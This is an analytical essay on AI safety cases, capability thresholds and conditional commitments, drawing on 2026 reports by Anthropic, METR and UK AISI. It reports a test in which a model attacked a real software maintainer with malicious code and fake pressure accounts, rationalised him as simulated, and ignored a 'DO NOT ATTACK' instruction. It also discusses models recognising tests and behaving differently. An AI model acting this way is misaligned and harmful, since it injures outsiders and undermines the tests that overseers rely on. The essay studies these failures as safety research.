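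Outside review of this part was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can demand the calculations and refuse the licence. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), so fuller scrutiny is possible when a company agrees to it.

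### When a model recognises the test

The AISI incident came to light on 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after the cut-off date of Anthropic's case. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The model's written reasoning described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

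Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulator with no internet connection. Before each replay, they added facts to the summary of earlier work given to the model, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

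The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files, and sometimes to the date being 2026, though that was the correct year. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that would let the model finish its task, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning.

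This is a problem for two kinds of evidence in a safety case. A developer can't learn how a model will act on a long job just by asking it what would be wrong. Tracing a model's known misbehaviour to an effort to do the job well, as in Claim 2, also gives little reassurance if doing the job well can include attacking a stranger.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According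 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better alignment or from the models suspecting a test.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate b in the rest. The testers will see a misbehaviour rate of

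(1 − s) × b.

If the testers see failures in 1% of runs, and the model recognised 90% of the tests, then b is 10%. Recognised tests also weaken the evidence from a clean record. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which by the usual formula would support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on its failure rate. If it had recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only 30 would count, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 10. If a model recognised every test, even a million passes would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The testers also have to estimate s, and they can count only the suspicions that the model writes down in its reasoning or reports when asked.

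A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would if it thought the consequences were real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate its bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of one. Models also make such statements in ordinary use, and OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

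A pump behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but a model that can tell it is being tested may not. Good test results therefore become weaker evidence of safety as models get better at spotting tests, though bad results keep most of their value. Better disguised tests would help, but developers would have to keep improving the disguise as models improve.

The same experiment shows why a safety case must specify which argument it relies on. GPT-5.5 also never delivered malicious code, but it stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because it reasoned that the attack was out of bounds or harmful. GPT-5.5's score of zero therefore looks more like evidence of inability than of trustworthiness, and the two OpenAI models that followed it, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scored 7% and 32%.

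### Whether the case comes too late

Much of this evidence concerns a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues think this is the problem with AI safety cases in general. An airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because the test aircraft didn't crash. They argue that AI safety cases tend to start after training has finished, and in effect conclude that the model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it.

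Feakins and colleagues would like the safety case to influence decisions much earlier. Before training, managers could consider whether to use an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. During training, developers could change the data or methods to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. Feakins and colleagues also object to the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. If anything, they say, a more capable and opaque system needs a more careful organisation around it. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the record of such cases in nuclear power and aviation, a justification that fails if the researchers leave out the methods behind that record.

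AI developers have a partial excuse, because some of the case has to wait until there is a trained model to test. Anthropic's case does include a claim about whether its training process could have produced misalignment, but the claim is about training that has already happened. Feakins and colleagues' criticism seems right about the decisions developers control, such as what data to use, how to grade the model's answers, and whether to pause training partway to examine the model. A developer that has to write down its reasons before spending a large sum on training is more likely to change its mind than one that writes them down afterwards.

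Lee and colleagues address the poor fit differently, by giving developers reusable templates. A developer would choose a type of claim, such as one about the system's abilities or the limits on its behaviour, and then a type of argument, such as a comparison, a causal explanation or an estimate of risk. The developer would match the argument with suitable evidence, from test results to expert opinion. Lee and colleagues combine these templates into patterns for situations that older safety cases rarely had to cover, including models that keep changing and decisions where nobody knows the right answer. They try the approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

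The pattern for cases with no right answer relies on comparison. If nobody can say which bid should have won, the developer can at least argue that the system does no worse than the officials who did the job before. This argument is sensible, although Lee and colleagues point out that the existing process may never have had its own safety assessment. It is much less useful for AGI, because no earlier system did the same job at the same scale.

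They also imagine software that updates the case after each round of testing, a second tool for regulators to check that the case is complete, and a registry of approved versions. This would partly answer the complaint about timing, since the case would start with a risk assessment at the design stage. A template can also help a reviewer notice a missing argument, but it can't supply one, and a company in a hurry may fill in every box without much thought.

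### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. Contractors had finished the Nimrod's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards on their list open.

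The Nimrod had drawings, and an engineer who examined them properly could have seen the pipe next to the fuel. The failure was in the people and not the method, which is the usual defence of safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but make them shorter and write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. That defence is less reassuring for AI. If a team can write a worthless case for an aircraft whose plans are on file, a team with no plans can presumably do it more easily, and a reviewer will find it harder to notice. Relying on the Nimrod's thirty years of safe flying also resembles arguing that a new model is safe because earlier models caused no catastrophe.

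Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argued in 2011 that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She proposed that engineers instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

A company can respond to Leveson's objection by trying hard to find hazards and basing its safety case on that analysis. It can also ask someone else to argue that the system is unsafe. For its 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) asked an internal stress-testing team and METR to comment, and gave both the passages it had removed from the public version. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers originally meant risk cases to replace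 safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their point about the term's history is fair, but a written risk case still answers Leveson directly, particularly if its author doesn't work for the developer.

### Whether strong cases will arrive in time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a 2025 essay that if very capable AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases strong enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, and unlikely to stop if they can't. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint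 applies to bad safety cases.

That addresses Greenblatt's complaint about reasoning better than it addresses his forecast. Companies have since produced more than a pessimist might have expected, and a 186-page report that concedes four serious limitations is useful to outsiders. Yet Anthropic says safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has severe misalignment that nobody knew about. An aviation regulator would not accept that level of assurance for a wing. So far Greenblatt looks right that strong cases are not arriving quickly, but a weak published case still gives outsiders specific claims to challenge, which unsorted test results would not.

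### A case for a system that does not exist

Nobody can complete a safety case for AGI before AGI exists, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. But developers can write the claims and arguments first and leave gaps for the evidence. AISI's sketches for frontier models roughly follow this approach, and Mylius was able to look for hazards in one of them.

For System A, the top claim might be that the company can use it for its own research for six months without a catastrophe. Inability arguments will mostly be unavailable for a system that capable, so the sketch has to rely on safeguards and trustworthiness. For the safeguards, the company needs an upper estimate of what the system could do to get past them. It might begin to make that estimate from smaller versions, with a wide margin in case of surprises like the one at Hanford. For trustworthiness, it needs tests that the system doesn't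 recognise as tests and a record of how each training decision might have affected the system's aims. The company can start keeping that record on the first day of training, and it would be very hard to reconstruct a year later.

A sketch for System B runs into problems sooner because its test results soon go out of date. The company has to choose between switching off learning after release, repeating the tests on a schedule, and finding a way to measure how far the system has drifted. Switching off learning is much easier while the system is still being planned than after customers have paid for a system that learns.

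Writing the sketch early also lets the company state which findings would invalidate the argument, such as a certain test result or a certain rate of test recognition, before anyone has a finished product to protect. Outside reviewers can criticise the reasoning before there is any evidence that might sway them, and ask for the access they would need later.

A team can fill some gaps with a few months of work, but nobody currently knows how to fill others, such as how to show that a system will behave well in situations it has never encountered. A sketch with that kind of gap can't support a decision to release anything, but it can be a good reason to delay training the system until someone has an idea of how to fill the gap.

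## Capability thresholds as triggers for safeguards

A developer that can't complete a safety case still has to decide how heavily to guard each model it trains. The largest developers use capability thresholds for this. They write down an ability that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and test new models for it. A model that has the ability needs stronger safeguards. Developers can apply a threshold without knowing how the model works, so one written for language models could also apply to an architecture that no one has invented yet.

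Fermi's team in Chicago could predict when their reactor would go critical by plotting one measurement against the number of finished layers. Capability thresholds are an attempt to anticipate danger from AI in a similar way, but without a theory comparable to neutron physics. They work only if danger rises with capability, testers can measure capability and do so before anyone is harmed, and the company chose the right capabilities to test.

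### Whether danger follows capability

Most large harms require some level of ability, since a model that can't plan a break-in can't carry one out on its own. But two equally capable systems can pose very different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable is open to anyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

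A system's inclinations matter too. Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests, but it attacked outsiders far less often in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested. Ranking the two models by cyber ability alone would make the newer one the more dangerous, which may well be wrong.

Anthropic partly accepts this point in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risk. One of the policy's four thresholds concerns misaligned systems. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and if it has a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. Anthropic therefore uses the heading "capability or usage threshold". A company could cross this threshold without training a new model,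 just by giving an existing one more access. Including usage makes the threshold a better guide to danger, but testers can't check it by examining the model alone.

### Whether testers can measure capability

Thresholds describe effects in the world, but testers usually have to measure something easier to observe. They won't, for example, give a model to a hundred novices and count how many produce a weapon. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in advance, in great detail, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

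The tests are also becoming too easy to show the limits of the strongest models. In June METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. From these weaknesses and other evidence, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks did not establish an upper limit, and METR would have needed to write harder ones to get it from testing alone.

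Anthropic has the same trouble with its own tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, its best task-based measures of automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models did so well that a better model couldn't score noticeably higher. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which is a problem because thresholds are most useful when abilities are growing fast.

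### The zone of ambiguity

Some tests can rule out a danger but can't confirm it, and biological risk is an example. Anthropic (2026) issued the third version of its policy in February, after more than two years of working with earlier ones, and described biological risk as lying in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did well enough on quick tests that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the scores weren't convincing evidence that the risk was high either.

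Some invented numbers show how a test can be this lopsided. Suppose a model that could really help a novice make a weapon passes a written test of laboratory knowledge 99% of the time, and a knowledgeable but harmless model passes it 80% of the time. A tester begins by thinking the two possibilities equally likely. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%.

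If it passes, the chance rises only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%.

Tests of weapons-related knowledge were very useful during the years when models failed them, but they provide almost no information once every model passes. A trial with people in a laboratory would be more informative, because making a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Such a trial can take months, though, and the model's developer may have released a stronger model by the time it ends.

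In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the danger, although it had not established that the model needed them. This is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty, but it means that safeguards are triggered when a company can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A company will reach that threshold sooner than one that requires the model to have the ability.

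The ambiguity now concerns the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons that might cause a catastrophe. It meets the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whose skills a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met the lower threshold but not the higher, "with some uncertainty". The uncertainty is likely to persist, since there are even fewer ways to test a model on work that so few people can do.

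### Whether the measurement comes in time

Developers often describe these checks as pre-deployment tests, to be finished before customers get the model. That is too late for some dangers, because an AI company's own staff may use a model for months before its release, and the company may never release it at all. In August Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its top public model. Such a model could still sabotage safety research or speed up the development of its successor.

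The threshold also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a company tests for an ability every six months, takes a month to run the tests, and needs another two to strengthen its safeguards. If a model gains the ability the day after a test, nine months will pass before the safeguards are ready. The company therefore has to set its threshold at a level that its models reach at least nine months before they become dangerous, which requires forecasting how quickly they will improve.

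### Three companies and three lists

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds, but their lists only partly overlap. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the date of each document matters. The table below compares Anthropic's July version with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised theirs since.

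| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Helps people with basic training make weapons; separately, replaces rare experts in making new ones | "High": helps novices create known threats. "Critical": helps experts create highly dangerous new ones | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
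| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the rate of progress | "High": like giving each researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or automates any AI research team at similar cost |

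The differences matter most where the companies use numbers. If AI doubled the rate of progress at all three, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in its "critical" level, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether twice as fast counts as substantial. An outsider who hears that one company has crossed its threshold and another hasn't therefore learns little about which has the more capable model.

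The three companies' lists also cover different capabilities. Anthropic tests and restricts its models' cyber abilities separately from this policy, so the AISI incident involved an ability that its table doesn't list. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Anthropic's current table omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which an earlier policy covered along with chemical and biological ones. Each decision may have good reasons, but the companies' models are similar, so the differences suggest that at least one list is missing something.

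This is the completeness problem from hazard analysis. A company that names losses first, as in STPA, could at least check which loss each threshold guards against and whether any loss has no threshold.

### Counting computation instead

A developer can avoid most of these measurement problems by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training a model. As a rough rule, for a model that uses all of its weights on every piece of text,

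operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of text.

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law on frontier AI. The developer can calculate this number before training starts, and the model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming.

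Training computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between them keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both compute thresholds. The thresholds also miss many of the improvements developers make after the main training run. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's 2024 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in computation every year. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer, which adds nothing to its training computation.

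*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. A regulator tracking only the number of operations used in training would have seen nothing unusual. Computation is still an easy first filter for deciding which developers must run tests, but it is now a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, and a fixed threshold becomes less useful every year unless someone updates it.

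### How Anthropic defines automated AI research

The best-documented attempt to measure a model against a threshold concerns AI research. Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems, which would make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Its threshold also covers energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company currently measures only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

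In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic had set one form of this threshold at fully automating the work of a single entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 asks for much more. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, Anthropic meets it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which involves several conditions:

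- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall. It has to compare this both with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing much to research and with the fastest rate it has seen without that contribution, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra computation or a general rise in productivity.
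- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The word "double" caused some confusion, and in April Anthropic clarified the definition after readers asked about it. Progress in AI compounds like interest. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and methods that are three times as efficient, which together are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times the computation. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives

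9 × 9 = 81.

Doubling the 9 would give only 18, which is about 1.3 years of normal progress (ln 18 / ln 9). The ninefold gain is just an illustration. In 2024 Anthropic put the actual yearly gain at about 35 times, and doubling that rate of progress would mean a gain of 1,225 times (35²) in a year.

Making every researcher twice as productive would have a much smaller effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, explains why in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve the methods, while much of the growth in computation comes from buying more chips. If computation keeps tripling each year, the methods have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that means three years of normal improvement in one. Researchers also need computation for their experiments. In a simple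 model where labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computation for experiments grows as before, methods improve in proportion to the square root of the speed at which people work. If people work L times as fast, the overall rate of progress becomes

(1 + √L) / 2

times the old one. Doubling everyone's speed gives about 1.2. To reach 2, people have to work nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the real figure may be around ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

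If that is roughly right, the threshold gives quite a late warning, because a company's staff will depend on AI for most of their work by the time the company meets it. A threshold on researchers' speed would give earlier notice, though it would be harder to measure. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. By the formula above, that would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, since the formula is crude and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

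### August to November 2026

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

The August report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2. As Brinsa describes it, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor".

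In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed by 15 July. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 times, instead of 81 times at an acceleration of 2, a difference too small to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then. "Less than 2" was therefore defensible, but as METR suggested, "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

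METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. The evaluators had about eleven weeks of access to internal records and staff, though they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

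Part of the evidence is a score that combines many tests. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models improved on this score 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, most of which fit the data about equally well, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it is. However, scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

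METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. Short accounts such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which opens with the company working around twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly leave out these qualifications.

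Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a real concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase its risks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, whereas they could check a published reactor calculation themselves.

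The remaining steps came in documents for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires US companies to describe the risks of their business. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the reason, which was "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models.

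A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which had examined an early version in September, also thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. A model can be unable to replace the company's researchers even while the company, using that model and others, expects to progress twice as fast as it used to.

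A capability threshold normally measures whether a model can do a task, which testers can check by giving it the task. The second statement, however, is about the rate of progress of a whole company, including its staff, computers and unreleased models, and no one can find that rate by testing the model that is waiting for approval. If a threshold counts as met once a company expects the acceleration, the company can act before the acceleration shows up in test scores. But outsiders then have to judge a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

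Cotra had concluded on 6 November, from METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is plausible, but it depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a particular 19-month period, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If progress in an earlier period was faster than METR's baseline, the same recent progress would count as less than a doubling.

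### Setting the trigger below the line

With measurements this rough, a company that waits for a clear reading of 2 will often act late. Suppose its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 95% of the time, about as precise as METR's interval for the combined score. To have a 95% chance of acting by the time the true acceleration reaches 2, the company has to act when its estimate reaches about 1.5.

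This rule also produces more false alarms. If the true figure is only 1.2, it will still raise one about 10% of the time. A false alarm does little harm if the safeguard is easy to adopt, such as keeping better records of what models do inside the company. But if the safeguard delays a product by months, managers will object, and their objection may be reasonable.

An alarm set at 1.5 would have gone off over the private August figure of 1.97. It would have gone off again in late September, when another Anthropic system card gave an estimate of at least 1.5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic seems open to such an alarm, since its policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

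Faster progress also shortens the warning a company gets. The firm that tests every six months and takes another three to respond needs nine months' warning. In the policy's example, models improve about fivefold in nine months at the normal rate, and 27-fold at twice that rate. At the faster rate, a trigger that used to give nine months' warning would give four and a half, and the safeguards would arrive too late unless the company tested more often or lowered the trigger.

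### Thresholds for the two imaginary systems

An AGI would cross almost every threshold in these lists more or less by definition, so testing it for each dangerous ability would add little. Thresholds are more useful before AGI is built, for deciding when a company should start building the safeguards an AGI will need.

Thresholds suit System A, the larger successor to today's models, fairly well. Its training would use more computation than that of any earlier model, so it would cross any computation threshold that they crossed. Testers already know how to get the best out of similar models, and its weights stay fixed after release, so their results would not go out of date as quickly as System B's. The main difficulty is that System A may score at or near the maximum on tests that worked for its predecessors. A developer can prepare by writing harder tests while it is still training smaller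 versions, and by treating a perfect score as a sign that the system's full capability is still unknown.

System B, which has a new architecture, needs so little computation to train that it might never trigger a computation threshold. The capability thresholds would still apply in principle. But testers who have spent years learning to prompt language models may not know how to draw out System B's abilities, and could easily mistake their own inexperience for the system's weakness. A low score from System B would therefore be weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from System A.

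System B can also cross a threshold after release, while working for customers. Because each copy learns different things, the company would have to test copies from several workplaces often. If the company tests monthly, waits two weeks for results and needs six weeks to add safeguards, it has to detect each ability about three months before that ability becomes dangerous. With almost no experience of similar systems, nobody could say what System B looks like three months before that point. The company could give itself more time by limiting how much each copy learns between tests.

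## Conditional commitments and whether they hold

A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated action if its model crosses a capability threshold, as in "if our model can help a novice make a biological weapon, we won't release it until we can stop it from doing so." Without such a promise, the threshold doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a company can announce that its model has crossed it and carry on as before.

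People can make a conditional commitment before they know what will trigger it, so it suits a technology with no agreed design. Two engineers may disagree about whether AGI is three years away or thirty, and about how it will work, yet agree on what a company should do if a model turns out to be able to design weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for this approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under his proposal, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a specific dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. Companies could then prepare for severe risks without holding back work that may prove harmless.

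The promise can protect people only if someone notices the trigger in time, the promise specifies a response, the response is feasible by the time it is due, and the company carries it out even if that is very expensive.

A company can't easily specify its response without a design, because nobody can say which protections will work on a system whose workings they don't know. It can fully describe stopping in advance, though, because it can stop training, selling or using a system of any architecture as long as it still controls the system. But stopping is also likely to be the most expensive response.

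### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. It also promised to pause if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. At the higher levels, this promise was therefore the main commitment the company could be held to.

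Anthropic changed the details several times before February 2026, and its changelog gives reasons for most of the changes. In October 2024 the company doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent testing left too little time for better testing. It also decided that reaching an early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, no longer required ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define each level's tests by the time it was developing models at the level below.

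On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and it switched on ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal the model added little to it. That may well be right, but the change would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had made it a year before needing the safeguards.

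### The promise that held

The switch to ASL-3 is still the best evidence that conditional commitments can work. Anthropic wasn't sure that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, but it made the switch anyway, and the response it had specified proved feasible. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop them, and says some other companies have since adopted similar ones.

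This was a fairly easy test of the company's willingness, though. Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, and it didn't have to stop selling anything, so keeping this commitment doesn't show that it would keep a commitment to halt sales.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, issued on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards but withdrew the promise to pause. Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments two years earlier, led the rewrite.

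Part of the explanation was feasibility. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed such protection, but found they had moved slowly. It could have defined the higher levels in its own policy so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that as contrary to the policy's spirit.

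Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, arguing that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The old commitment also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been met, because doing so would require a very burdensome response. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, gives this as a second justification for the change. Dropping the required response removes the incentive, but it also removes the protection the response provided. A company could instead have let someone else decide when the threshold had been met.

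The strength of the competition argument depends on how much a company loses by falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that job candidates who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic have made those companies much more interested in its practices. He concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, focuses on this concession. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best safety standard is still far too low.

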